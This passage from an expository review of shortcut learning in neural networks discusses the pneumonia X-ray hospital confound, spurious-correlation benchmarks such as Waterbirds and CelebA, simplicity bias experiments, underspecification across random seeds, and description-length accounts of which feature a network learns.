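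More accurate ImageNet networks tended to have smaller gaps, although they were also better at classifying backgrounds alone. They were better at using both cues, especially the object. This is some evidence against a strict trade-off between accuracy and robustness to backgrounds.

Plain backgrounds are an alternative to random ones, but a black background may itself influence a network. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) uses three backgrounds as controls: black, white, and random noise whose coarse patterns are stronger than its fine ones, as in natural images.

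### Hospital markers in chest X-rays

The pneumonia network in the opening section comes from Zech, Badgeley and colleagues' 2018 paper, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained it on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% were labeled as pneumonia, and from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% were.

Zech and colleagues measured performance by AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUC is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

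The network's AUC was 0.931 on pooled new X-rays from the two training hospitals, but 0.815 on X-rays from a third hospital system, in Indiana. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using the images, gave an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled data. This worked well because about nine in ten patients with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, compared with about one in five patients without it.

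The pooled score of 0.931 exaggerated the network's ability to read X-rays. Knowing the hospital doesn't help to rank patients within a single hospital, and there the same network scored 0.805 (Mount Sinai) and 0.733 (NIH). Its score of 0.815 in Indiana was no worse than these, so the drop from 0.931 isn't evidence that its ability to read X-rays failed to transfer. The Indiana estimate is also imprecise, because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia.

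Another experiment gives better evidence that networks use a patient's hospital to predict pneumonia. Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, training hospitals pooled | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
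| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital predicted pneumonia, performance rose on the pooled data but not in Indiana. It may have fallen in Indiana, which would mean that the model used the lungs less because it relied on the hospital, but the confidence intervals there are wide and overlap.

The heat maps that revealed the metal token came from a separate network that Zech and colleagues had trained to identify the hospital, not from the pneumonia network. Covering the token would not have prevented a network from identifying the hospital. When they divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough on their own to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

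This is another structural conflict, as in case (b). The lungs are an imperfect cue and knowing the hospital adds information, so the most accurate predictor on the pooled data has to use both. Some of that information may reflect labelling practice rather than disease. At Mount Sinai, an X-ray was labelled positive if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other hospitals.

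Testing at a new hospital would not expose every shortcut. Many X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show the chest tube that treats it. Zech and colleagues note that a network could learn to detect the tube and miss patients who do not yet have one. Such a network might do well at every hospital but be of little use for diagnosis.

### How the standard benchmarks work

In these studies, researchers had to infer how much the spurious feature influenced the network. But the standard benchmarks record that feature for each example, so researchers can measure accuracy separately for each combination of label and spurious feature.

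Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds benchmark by cutting birds out of an existing collection of photographs and pasting them onto new scenes. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The water scenes show oceans or lakes, and the land scenes show bamboo or broadleaf forest. The training set has 4,795 pictures:

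| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

About 95% of each kind of bird appears on its usual background. In the validation and test sets, each kind is split evenly between the two backgrounds, because the rare groups would otherwise be too small to measure well.

The other three benchmarks use existing data without editing it:

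- CelebA is a collection of photographs of celebrities, in which the task is to tell whether a person is blond. The spurious feature is gender, since 94% of the people labelled blond are women. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures show blond men.
- MultiNLI consists of pairs of sentences. The task is to tell whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions often contain "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing", because of habits of the people who wrote the sentences. The smallest of the six groups, implied sentences that contain one of these words, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples.
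- CivilComments consists of online comments labelled as toxic or not. The spurious feature is the mention of a group of people, such as women, Muslims or Black people. The usual version has eight such categories and 16 overlapping groups, one for each category and label.

For a classifier f and a group g, let

A_g(f) = P(f(X) = Y | the example belongs to group g).

The two usual scores are

worst-group accuracy = min over g of A_g(f),

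mean accuracy = Σ_g p_g A_g(f),

where p_g is the group's share of the training set (the formula for the mean assumes that the groups don't overlap). The weights p_g make the mean an estimate of accuracy on the training distribution, even though the Waterbirds test set has a different mix of groups. Waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the training set, so they barely affect the mean.

*Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) reports the following percentages for ordinary training (ERM), using a ResNet-50 for images and BERT, a 2018 language model, for text. The last column gives our view of which of the four cases from the opening section each benchmark most resembles.

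| Benchmark | Worst group | Mean | Gap | Closest case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 98.1 | 23.2 | (c) |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 95.3 | 48.4 | (c), with some of (b) |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 82.8 | 16.9 | between (b) and (c) |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 92.1 | 36.5 | (b) |

### Are these benchmarks ties?

In Waterbirds, the bird is a better cue than the background, as in case (c), although people often cite the dataset as an example of a network choosing between equally good cues. The species determines the label in every picture, apart from labelling errors, while the background is wrong in 240 of the 4,795. Kirichenko and colleagues also made a version in which the background always matched, so the two cues were equally good, as in case (a). Worst-group accuracy was then 38.4%, compared with 73.8% at a correlation of 95% and 91.9% when each kind of bird appeared equally often on both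 backgrounds.

A network may misclassify a bird that a person would recognise. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained and tested a ResNet-50 on birds against plain grey, it classified 95.5% of the birds correctly in the class where it did worse. The background could help with the birds the network misclassified, so some reliance on it may still lower the expected loss.

In CelebA, gender is a poor cue by itself. About 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, so someone who knew only a person's gender would do best to always answer "not blond". But gender helps when the hair colour is borderline, because the odds of a "blond" label are then more than ten times higher for a woman than for a man. The most accurate predictor would therefore use gender too, as in case (b). If the hair always determined the label, this would be case (c).

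In MultiNLI, the meaning of the two sentences should determine the label, as in case (c), but the network gets 17% of all examples wrong. Negation words may help it classify examples whose meaning it fails to capture. We place CivilComments closest to case (b) because toxicity is partly a matter of judgement, so even a careful reading of the text does not determine the label, and the mention of a group can carry extra information about it.

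None of the four datasets looks like case (d), in which the network cannot compute the intended rule. With the same architectures, training methods that target the worst group raise its accuracy to about 90% on Waterbirds and CelebA. The improvement is smaller on MultiNLI (to 78%) and CivilComments (to 70%), as we would expect if the intended feature is less reliable or harder to extract there.

### How much the training recipe matters

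The figure of 74.9% for Waterbirds is not a fixed property of ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues trained the same architecture by ERM in three ways and got very different results:

| ERM on Waterbirds | Worst group, training set | Worst group, test set | Mean, test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long training, usual settings | 100.0 | 60.0 | 97.3 |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 35.7 | 21.3 | 95.7 |
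| One pass through the data | 7.1 | 6.7 | 93.8 |

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) report a worst-group accuracy of 68.8% for another recipe in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*. Across these results, it ranges from 7% to 75%, while mean accuracy varies by less than five points.

After one pass through the training set, the network misclassified almost every example in its worst group, as we would expect if it were following the background. With long training, it fitted every exception in the training set, and its accuracy on new examples from its worst group rose to 60%. It must therefore have learned something about birds from the exceptions, not just memorised them. But the gap between 100% accuracy on the training exceptions and 60% on new examples suggests that it also memorised some of them.

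Class imbalance makes these figures harder to interpret. Only 23% of the training pictures show waterbirds, so a network may tend to predict "landbird" in uncertain cases, whatever the background. A low score on waterbirds in a forest can reflect this tendency as well as reliance on the background.

### Criticisms of the benchmarks

Waterbirds images are artificial composites, and a gull pasted into a bamboo forest may be hard to classify because the picture is cluttered or odd. Kirichenko and colleagues trained one network only on birds against grey backgrounds, so it could not have learned any link between birds and backgrounds. Its worst-group accuracy on the ordinary test pictures was 75.2%, about the same as that of a network trained on the original data (73.8%). A network trained on balanced backgrounds is a better comparison because it had seen the same kind of composite, and it scored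 91.9%. By that comparison, the correlation lowers worst-group accuracy by about 18 points, though the balanced training set also contained many more examples of the rare combinations.

Waterbirds, whose birds come from a collection called CUB, also has labelling errors, so *Mitigating Spurious Correlation* and similar work now use corrected versions.

About 4% of CUB's species labels are wrong, according to *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020). If all those errors confused landbirds with waterbirds, the bird would match the label in 96% of the pictures, and the background would match it in 95%. Most of the errors probably don't mix up the two groups, since people are more likely to confuse one gull with another than a gull with a sparrow.

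Labelling errors matter more in a rare group. If annotators had mislabelled 1% of the dark-haired men in CelebA as blond, those pictures, about 670 of them, would make up nearly half of the 1,387 "blond men" in the training set. The true error rate must be well below 1%, or no method could reach 90% accuracy on the worst group. Labelling errors can therefore explain only a small part of CelebA's 48-point gap.

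*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found a related problem in an image benchmark built from pictures that models had got wrong. The five most accurate models made 42% to 48% of their errors on pictures flagged as mislabelled. Waterbirds was not built this way, but the result is a reason to check the labels before treating the last few errors on any benchmark as evidence of a shortcut.

The rare groups are also small samples. The 56 waterbirds on land have to represent 17 kinds of bird, from albatrosses to loons. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the minority group and found that worst-group accuracy dropped notably for most training methods it compared. A good score on the standard test set may therefore depend on which species are in it.

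A further criticism concerns pretraining. The networks for Waterbirds and CelebA start from weights trained on ImageNet, which has dozens of bird categories, so they can recognise many birds before they see the benchmark. The scores therefore tell us which features a pretrained network comes to use, and much less about which features a network would learn from scratch. Izmailov and colleagues found that the choice of pretraining strongly affects how well the intended feature can be decoded. With a newer pretrained network and a refitted last layer, they reached a worst-group accuracy of 97% on Waterbirds and 92% on CelebA, but only 50% on a collection of satellite images, which look nothing like ImageNet photographs. (That task also has 62 classes, so it is harder in other ways.)

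Most methods for improving worst-group accuracy use group labels to choose their settings, even when they don't use them in training. Someone who doesn't know that the background is a problem has no such labels. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that their balanced validation set makes tuning easier than it would be in practice. The choice of settings can affect worst-group accuracy. Of their three ERM recipes on CelebA, the one with the highest mean accuracy (95.8%) had a worst-group accuracy of 37.8%, while another had a mean accuracy of 94.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. This criticism applies mainly to comparisons between remedies, because the ERM results from Kirichenko and colleagues did not use group labels.

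We can also learn little from these scores about current vision-language and chat models. Such a model can classify a bird from a written prompt without training on Waterbirds. In that case, the 95% correlation in the benchmark's training set has no effect on it. If the model fails on gulls in forests, the cause might be a correlation in its own, much larger training data, or the odd appearance of the composites. Distinguishing between these causes would again require a control like the same-class backgrounds of Xiao and colleagues.

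## Which feature does a network pick when several predict the label perfectly?

On Waterbirds, how much a network relies on the background depends on its inductive bias and on how many training images show waterbirds on land. To study the effect of inductive bias separately, researchers build training sets in which each of several features determines the label on its own, as in case (a).

### One simple feature among many complex ones

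Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, made inputs that are lists of 50 numbers, or coordinates, each of which determines the label. They used two kinds of coordinate:

- On a linear coordinate, positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and negative examples between −1 and −0.1, so one threshold separates them.
- On a slab coordinate, the two classes alternate in bands along the line. Separating them takes four thresholds if there are five bands (a 5-slab coordinate) and six if there are seven (a 7-slab coordinate).

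"The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks" measures a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of linear pieces in a decision boundary that classifies as well as possible using that feature alone. A linear coordinate needs 1 piece, a 5-slab needs 4 and a 7-slab needs 6. One of the paper's datasets has one linear coordinate and 49 5-slabs, and another has one 5-slab and 49 7-slabs.

In a third dataset, each image is a handwritten digit from MNIST stacked on a small photograph from CIFAR-10. A 0 always appears with a car and a 1 with a truck. Shah and colleagues treat the digit as the simple feature, although they didn't count linear pieces for either half of the image.

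To find out which features a trained network uses, they scrambled one set of features at a time:

1. Record the network's scores on new examples.
2. In each example, replace the simple feature with its value in another example drawn at random, and leave the label and everything else alone. The simple feature now carries no information about the label.
3. Restore the simple feature, and replace all the complex features in the same way.

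A network that uses only the simple feature will drop to chance accuracy in step 2 and be unaffected in step 3. A rule that uses both features gives a different pattern. For example, a classifier might answer "water bird" if either the bird or the background points that way. Scrambling either cue would lower its accuracy to 75%, because it would still get every water bird right but only half the land birds.

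The table shows the AUC after each kind of scrambling. AUC here is the area under the precision-recall curve, whereas the X-ray study used the ROC curve. Guessing still gives about 0.5 because the classes are of equal size.

| Data | Networks | Simple feature scrambled | Complex features scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear, 49 5-slabs | Fully connected, convolutional, recurrent | 0.49–0.51 | 1.00 |
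| One 5-slab, 49 7-slabs | Fully connected, convolutional, recurrent | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Digit and photograph | MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 | 0.50–0.52 | 1.00 |

Every network relied on the simplest feature alone. Scrambling the complex features barely changed the distribution of the networks' scores, so they were about as confident when the other 49 features contradicted the one they used. The same thing happened with a wide fully connected network given one simple feature and 249 complex ones. These networks could learn the complex features, since they used those features successfully when Shah and colleagues removed the simple one.

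The preference for simple features also persisted across changes of optimiser, activation function and regularisation, and across a hundredfold range of initial weight sizes. The initial weights affected the outcome only when they already favoured the complex features. Shah and colleagues took a network that classified by 7-slabs and trained it further on data that included a linear coordinate, and it came to use that coordinate as well. When they started from weights halfway between this network and a random one, the trained network relied only on the linear coordinate.

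The networks relied on one feature even though a rule combining all the features would have a larger margin, meaning that an input would have to change more before the classification flipped. With d equally good coordinates, the margin of a combined rule grows like √d. Small changes to the one feature the networks used were enough to fool them. When Shah and colleagues searched for a single small perturbation that would fool a network on most inputs, 99.6% of it fell on the linear coordinate in the first dataset and 99.3% on the digit in the pictures.

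In the picture dataset, the digit was in practice a slightly better cue than the photograph, since GoogLeNet reached only 95.4% accuracy on new examples when it had to tell cars from trucks by the photographs alone. Later work also qualifies the claim that networks ignore the photograph completely. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that networks do use it if the most important features are taken to be the top ranks in a spectral analysis (roughly, the strongest components), which is a different criterion from scrambling.

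### Colour before orientation

Shah and colleagues designed their features to differ in simplicity. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, instead tested deep neural networks (DNNs) on ordinary visual properties. They used pictures of simple shapes on a black background and made colour, shape, size and orientation vary together, so that each property alone determined the class. With three classes, for example, the first might contain only small red squares at one angle, and the second only medium blue ellipses at another.

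After training, they tested the network on all combinations of the properties and scored its answers against each cue in turn, as in the test with birds and backgrounds in the opening section. With three classes, random guessing would be right 33.3% of the time.

A fully connected network, a 20-layer ResNet and a vision transformer were each trained from ten random starting points. All three scored close to 100% for colour. The fully connected network and the transformer were at chance for the other features, while the ResNet made some use of size, then shape, then orientation. When colour no longer predicted the class, size became the preferred cue.

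On face photographs whose labels for ethnicity, gender and age all predicted the class, the networks generally relied more on ethnicity than on gender, and more on gender than on age. No single cue dominated, and the three together did not fully explain the networks' accuracy, so the networks were probably also using something the dataset does not label.

Scimeca and colleagues explain the order by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. No algorithm can compute it in general, so they instead estimated each cue's complexity by the number of weights in the smallest ResNet that could fit its labels with less than 1% training error. Colour took about 1,200 weights, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. Even 273,000 weights were not enough for orientation. The ranking matches the ResNet's order of preference.

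Their account of why complexity matters concerns the space of all weight settings. Earlier theoretical work had argued that if one chooses a network's weights at random, the probability of getting a particular function f satisfies roughly

p(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is the complexity of f, and a > 0 and b are constants that do not depend on f. Under this bound, any given complex function occupies only a tiny share of the weight space. If rules based on colour occupy a much larger share than rules based on orientation, training is more likely to end at one of them.

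Nobody can measure these shares directly in a network with hundreds of thousands of weights, but Scimeca and colleagues collected indirect evidence. They trained ResNets to follow each cue, using data in which only that cue predicted the label. They then moved the weights a random distance away and retrained the networks on data in which every cue predicted the label. Networks that had followed colour returned to it even when their weights had been moved far. Networks that had followed shape, size or orientation returned to the same cue only if the move was small, and otherwise drifted towards colour. The researchers also connected a colour solution to an orientation solution by a path of weight settings that all fitted the training data. Networks along this path classified by colour until close to the orientation end.

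This evidence is suggestive but incomplete. A one-dimensional path can give a poor idea of volumes in a space with so many dimensions. The distances at which networks lost their original cue ranked shape ahead of size, but the ResNet preferred size to shape. The formula is only an upper bound, so a simple function may still be rare. It also describes random weights rather than the weights that gradient descent finds. Finally, the comparison may have been unfair to orientation, since the networks struggled to fit its labels.

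### What counts as simple?

Researchers measure simplicity in many ways besides counting linear pieces or weights. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) lists others, including how few directions in the input space a network depends on and how close its decision boundary is to linear. It argues that these measures need carefully controlled datasets, and proposes one based on frequency. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) adds low-order interactions between inputs, low-order polynomials (Wilson's example in the opening section) and low-rank internal representations.

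Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use description length. They treat learning as the problem of sending the training labels in the shortest possible message, whose length is

L(h) + L(D | h),

where L(h) is the cost of describing the rule h and L(D | h) is the cost of describing the data D once the receiver has the rule. If two features both predict every label, the second cost is the same for both, and the feature with the shorter description wins however much data there is. More data can change the choice only if the complex feature predicts better.

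A feature can be simple by one measure and complex by another. A 7-slab coordinate is complex by the number of linear pieces, but it depends on a single direction in the input, as a linear coordinate does. Another example is a label that depends on whether the odd pixels in a picture are slightly brighter than the even ones, as in a faint checkerboard. One weighted sum and one threshold solve this task, so the feature is as simple as possible by the number of linear pieces, but it is among the most complex by spatial frequency because the pattern changes from each pixel to the next. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) uses frequency in this sense and finds that networks trained on textures often rely on a few coarse components of the image when many fine ones would predict better.

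These disagreements make simplicity bias too easy to defend, because one can usually find some measure by which the feature a network prefers is simpler. The claim is testable only if researchers choose the measure before they see which feature the network uses, as Shah and colleagues did. Scimeca and colleagues rank the cues using ResNets of varying width, and one of the networks whose preference they explain is also a ResNet. Their measure is therefore less independent and comes close to measuring availability.

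### When the linear feature loses

Ortiz-Jimenez, Modas and colleagues (2021), in *A neural anisotropic view of underspecification in deep learning*, found a case in which convolutional networks pass over a linear feature for a much more complex one. They divided the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five, then added a fourth channel to the three colour channels of each photograph. The new channel is a synthetic image

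x = εyv + w,

where y is the label (+1 or −1), v is a fixed pattern of pixels, ε is the strength of the pattern and w is random noise in every direction except v. Taking the weighted sum of the pixels with weights v removes the noise and leaves only the label, so a single linear boundary classifies the synthetic channel perfectly.

They varied only the choice of v. Before training, a network's output responds more strongly to some patterns than to others. Averaged over random initial weights, the response to a pattern v is

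α(v) = E[(v · ∇f)²],

where ∇f is the gradient of the network's output with respect to the input. They ranked a set of patterns by this quantity, and built a separate dataset for each pattern they tested.

A fully connected network always used the linear channel, as simplicity bias predicts. Two convolutional networks, the small LeNet and an 18-layer ResNet, each used either the linear channel or the photographs, but not both. They used the linear channel only when v was a pattern they responded to strongly. When their response to v was weak, they classified by the photographs, although this gave lower test accuracy.

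This is a counterexample to the claim that networks always pick the feature with the fewest linear pieces. Whatever v is, the feature has exactly one linear piece, and changing v only rotates the data, so which feature a network picks depends on how the data represent the feature and how the architecture responds to that representation. The result is still consistent with the broader idea that networks pick the feature they can extract most easily. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues note that networks also generalise poorly from a linear feature on its own when v is a pattern to which they respond weakly.

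The experiment shows that the reversal can happen, not that it is common. The researchers set the noise levels to produce a sharp switch between the two behaviours, and few natural features are both as faint and as reliable as the one they used. For the ResNet, the label moves the image a distance of 1 along v, while the noise has a typical length of about 96 (a standard deviation of 3 in each of 1,023 other directions).

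### Identical training, different behaviour

A given architecture may not choose the same feature as consistently as the experiments so far suggest. D'Amour and colleagues found much less consistency when they retrained realistic systems and changed only the random seed, the number that determines the initial weights and other random choices. After checking that the resulting networks did about equally well on held-out data, they compared them on stress tests, which are test sets that change the inputs in a specific way.

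The ImageNet experiment used 50 ResNet-50s trained from scratch and 30 copies of BiT (Big Transfer), a larger pretrained network. The copies were fine-tuned, meaning trained further on ImageNet, with different seeds and different ways of initialising the fine-tuning. The table gives mean accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across networks in brackets. ObjectNet contains photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions, and the other stress tests strongly distort the ordinary test pictures.

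| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

Accuracy varied about 20 times as much between the ResNet-50s on pixelated pictures as on held-out data. A network's held-out accuracy did little to predict its accuracy on distorted pictures. On ObjectNet, accuracy varied much less, though still more than chance errors would produce.

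These results show that ordinary training leaves robustness to distortion underspecified. They are weaker evidence about shortcuts, because a network can fail on pixelated pictures without relying on any spurious feature. The language experiments test for shortcuts more directly. D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT five times from scratch, then fine-tuned each of the five models 20 times for each task, using a new seed for each run. In one task, the model scores how similar two sentences are in meaning. To test for a gender shortcut, they compared the similarity of "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" with its similarity to "a man is walking", and did the same for many other professions. They correlated the difference with the percentage of women in each profession in the United States.

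On the ordinary test, all 100 models did about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 between their scores and human ratings. But the correlation with the gender statistics ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. In a second task, in which the model decides which person a pronoun refers to, accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5% while the gender correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Models with higher test scores did not reliably have stronger gender correlations, so accuracy on these tasks does not require a strong one.

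In a third set of experiments, D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 recurrent networks, with five random seeds for each of three designs, to predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours in advance from hospital records. Their scores on held-out data lay between 34.6 and 36.6 on a scale based on precision and recall. The time of a blood test and the choice of other tests ordered with it partly reflect hospital routine, which may differ at other hospitals. When the researchers shifted the recorded times and removed tests unrelated to the diagnosis, the networks' scores fell and varied more. Two networks that differed only in seed each changed many of their decisions in response, but mostly for different patients or at different times.

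### Why agreement between seeds proves little

An experiment by Shah and colleagues helps explain why networks sometimes rely on the same feature and sometimes on different ones. They trained several networks on data in which every coordinate was a 5-slab, so the features were equally simple and equally predictive. Networks with different random starting weights came to rely on different coordinates. When the researchers used 7-slabs and added one linear coordinate, every network relied on the linear one, even though it was noisy.

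If one feature is much easier to learn than the others, simplicity bias therefore leads networks to pick it whatever the random seed. If several are about equally easy, small differences in initialisation can determine which one a network picks. The same thing can happen in a linear model. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure from genetic variants, many of which are near-duplicates of each other, and chose at random which variant would represent each group of near-duplicates. The predictors did about equally well on British participants, but their performance varied far more on non-British ones.

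Differences between networks on a stress test are evidence of underspecification only if they aren't just sampling noise, so the size of the test set matters. D'Amour and colleagues also fine-tuned ten networks to recognise skin conditions, and accuracy varied noticeably between the networks for two skin types. Chance could easily explain the variation for one type (437 pictures), but was a less likely explanation for the other (798 pictures).

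Agreement between seeds can be misleading. In the dataset with one linear coordinate and 49 5-slabs, the 50 features tie by construction, but the networks all choose the linear one. Someone who saw only these networks might conclude that the linear feature was the most accurate cue available, which would be a structural conflict. Agreement in a small number of runs also doesn't establish that the choice is always the same. If ten runs out of ten use colour, the data are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a 26% chance that the next run will use something else (since 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). With 50 runs, the figure is 6%.

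The same problem applies to what networks share when they partly diverge. All 100 BERT models had a gender correlation of at least 0.26 on the pronoun task. The correlation varied above that level, so the training data did not fix its strength, but comparing seeds doesn't show whether the shared part comes from a structural conflict or from a bias common to all the runs. D'Amour and colleagues call their method conservative, and expect that varying the optimiser, the learning rate and other settings would reveal many more predictors with equally good held-out scores.

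A more direct test is to remove the suspect feature and retrain. If held-out accuracy doesn't fall, the feature wasn't necessary for that accuracy, regardless of how results vary across random seeds. D'Amour and colleagues did this in a preliminary experiment on the kidney records. A network trained without the timestamps predicted held-out cases just as well, so the recorded time wasn't necessary for that accuracy, although the pattern of blood tests may still have given the network some indication of the hour.

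## Does the preference survive when the shortcut predicts less well?

A network that relies on the simplest of several perfectly predictive features loses no accuracy on the training distribution. In case (c), the bird predicts the label better than the background, so relying on the background lowers accuracy. Li's linear classifier avoids that loss, but a network that extracts the background more easily than the bird may not.

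### A noisy feature beside 49 perfect ones

Shah and colleagues repeated their coordinate experiment with a less reliable simple feature. Each input had 49 7-slab coordinates, each of which still determined the label, and one noisy linear coordinate. For 90% of the examples, a single threshold on the linear coordinate separated the classes. For the other 10%, the coordinate took a random value between −0.1 and 0.1 regardless of the label. A guess based on it was right half the time for those examples, and 95% of the time overall.

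They trained fully connected networks with one or two hidden layers of 100 to 300 units. For each network, they searched over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay, and kept the settings with the best validation accuracy. Test accuracy was 94.0% to 94.9%. Scrambling the linear coordinate reduced it to 50%, so the networks were not using the slabs. When the researchers removed the linear coordinate, the same kinds of network learned the slabs from the same number of examples and reached 100%.

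The networks also classified 98.4% to 99.9% of their training examples correctly, although the linear coordinate alone correctly classifies only about 95%. They must have memorised most of the exceptions, because what they learned from those exceptions did not help them classify new examples.

Shah and colleagues point out that a failed search over settings doesn't rule out success with some other variant of gradient descent. The comparison with the slabs-only networks has a further weakness. Once a network uses the linear coordinate, only the 10% of examples in the noisy band provide much training signal for learning the slabs. The slabs-only networks could learn from every example, so their success doesn't show that a tenth of them would have been enough.

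### Varying predictivity and availability separately

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, built data in which they could change how easily a network extracts a feature without changing how well it predicts. Each example starts from two numbers, a shortcut feature z_s and a core feature z_c. A feature's predictivity is the probability that its sign matches the label. The network receives a list of 100 numbers,

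x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c,

where w_s and w_c are random directions of length 1. Raising the ratio α_s/α_c makes the shortcut more available, but both features remain recoverable from x.

Neither feature predicts the label perfectly, so the most accurate classifier uses both. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured each network's reliance on the shortcut relative to that classifier's. They tested each network on a grid of 900 combinations of z_s and z_c. A network scores +1 if its answers follow only the shortcut and −1 if they follow only the core feature. Its shortcut bias is this score minus the most accurate classifier's score.

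When the core feature and the shortcut both had a predictivity of 90%, an eight-layer network preferred whichever was more available. The network also preferred a shortcut with a predictivity below the core feature's 90%, if the shortcut was available enough.

In one setting that produced a bias, the shortcut had a predictivity of 85% and 64 times the amplitude of the core feature. Given the correlation between the features in these data, using the shortcut along with the core feature could raise accuracy only from 90% to 90.7%. The optimal classifier, which reaches 90.7%, gives the core feature about 2.5 times the shortcut's weight.

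The bias grew with network depth. It also depended on the activation function, which each hidden unit applies to its weighted sum of inputs. Without a non-linear activation function, a network of any depth can compute only a weighted sum of its inputs, and such linear networks were relatively unbiased. A single hidden layer of non-linear units was enough to produce a clear bias.

Hermann and colleagues support this with a proof about very wide networks with one hidden layer. Linear networks are equally sensitive to both features, regardless of how available each one is. Networks with ReLU units, which output zero whenever their weighted sum is negative, are more sensitive to the feature with the larger product aμ, where a is the feature's amplitude and μ is its average distance from zero, which rises with its predictivity. If the shortcut's predictivity is 85% and the other feature's is 90%,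 their μ values are 1.04 and 1.28, so the network is more sensitive to the shortcut once the shortcut's amplitude is 24% larger.

The paper calls the bias an inevitable consequence of non-linear architectures, but its proof doesn't support a claim that strong. The proof assumes little noise and replaces the exact formula for ReLU networks with a quadratic approximation. The two sensitivities also differ only from the ninth derivative onwards. The result therefore shows the direction of the bias but gives little information about its size.

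Hermann and colleagues found the same preference in images. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on pictures of a circle and a square, each with a colour that indicated the label. When the circle had four times the area of the square, the network relied too much on the circle, even if the circle was less predictive. Backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than the object does, so their area may be part of the reason networks use them.

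They then trained the same architecture from scratch on Waterbirds pictures in which the bird predicted the label 99% of the time. As they made the background more predictive, accuracy on birds with misleading backgrounds fell much faster than it would for an optimal classifier. Enlarging the bird, deleting patches of the background or turning the background grey each made the network rely more on the bird.

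The comparison with an optimal classifier is less convincing here. Someone who can recognise the birds would be right 99% of the time by relying on them, but these networks had at most 1,200 training pictures and no pretraining. A network that can't yet tell a gull from a sparrow can classify more accurately by using the background. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the networks preferred the background or had too little data to learn the birds.

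### How many examples should it take?

The description-length account of Marty and colleagues gives a way to calculate how much data the intended rule needs. Averaged over training sets of N examples, their idealised learner picks the rule p that minimises

L(p) + N · D(p),

where L(p) is again the cost of describing the rule. D(p) is the excess cost per label, which is how many more bits it takes on average to encode a label with the rule's predicted probabilities than with the true ones. Only the second term grows with N, so a simple rule has the advantage in small datasets and an accurate one in large datasets.

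Suppose that the intended rule takes 10,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut and makes no errors, so its excess cost is zero. A shortcut that is right with probability q, and that assigns this probability to its answer, has an excess cost of

D = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

bits per label. The intended rule wins once N · D exceeds 10,000.

| Shortcut is right | Excess bits per label | Examples needed | Exceptions among them |
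|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.286 | about 35,000 | about 1,750 |
| 99% | 0.081 | about 124,000 | about 1,240 |
| 100% | 0 | never | none |

Memorising the exceptions doesn't shorten the description much, because listing them takes about as many bits as it saves. In Waterbirds, 240 of the 4,795 pictures are exceptions, and a network that follows the background needs about 1,370 extra bits to encode them. By this account, a network should follow the background if the bird rule takes over 1,370 more bits to describe than the background rule.

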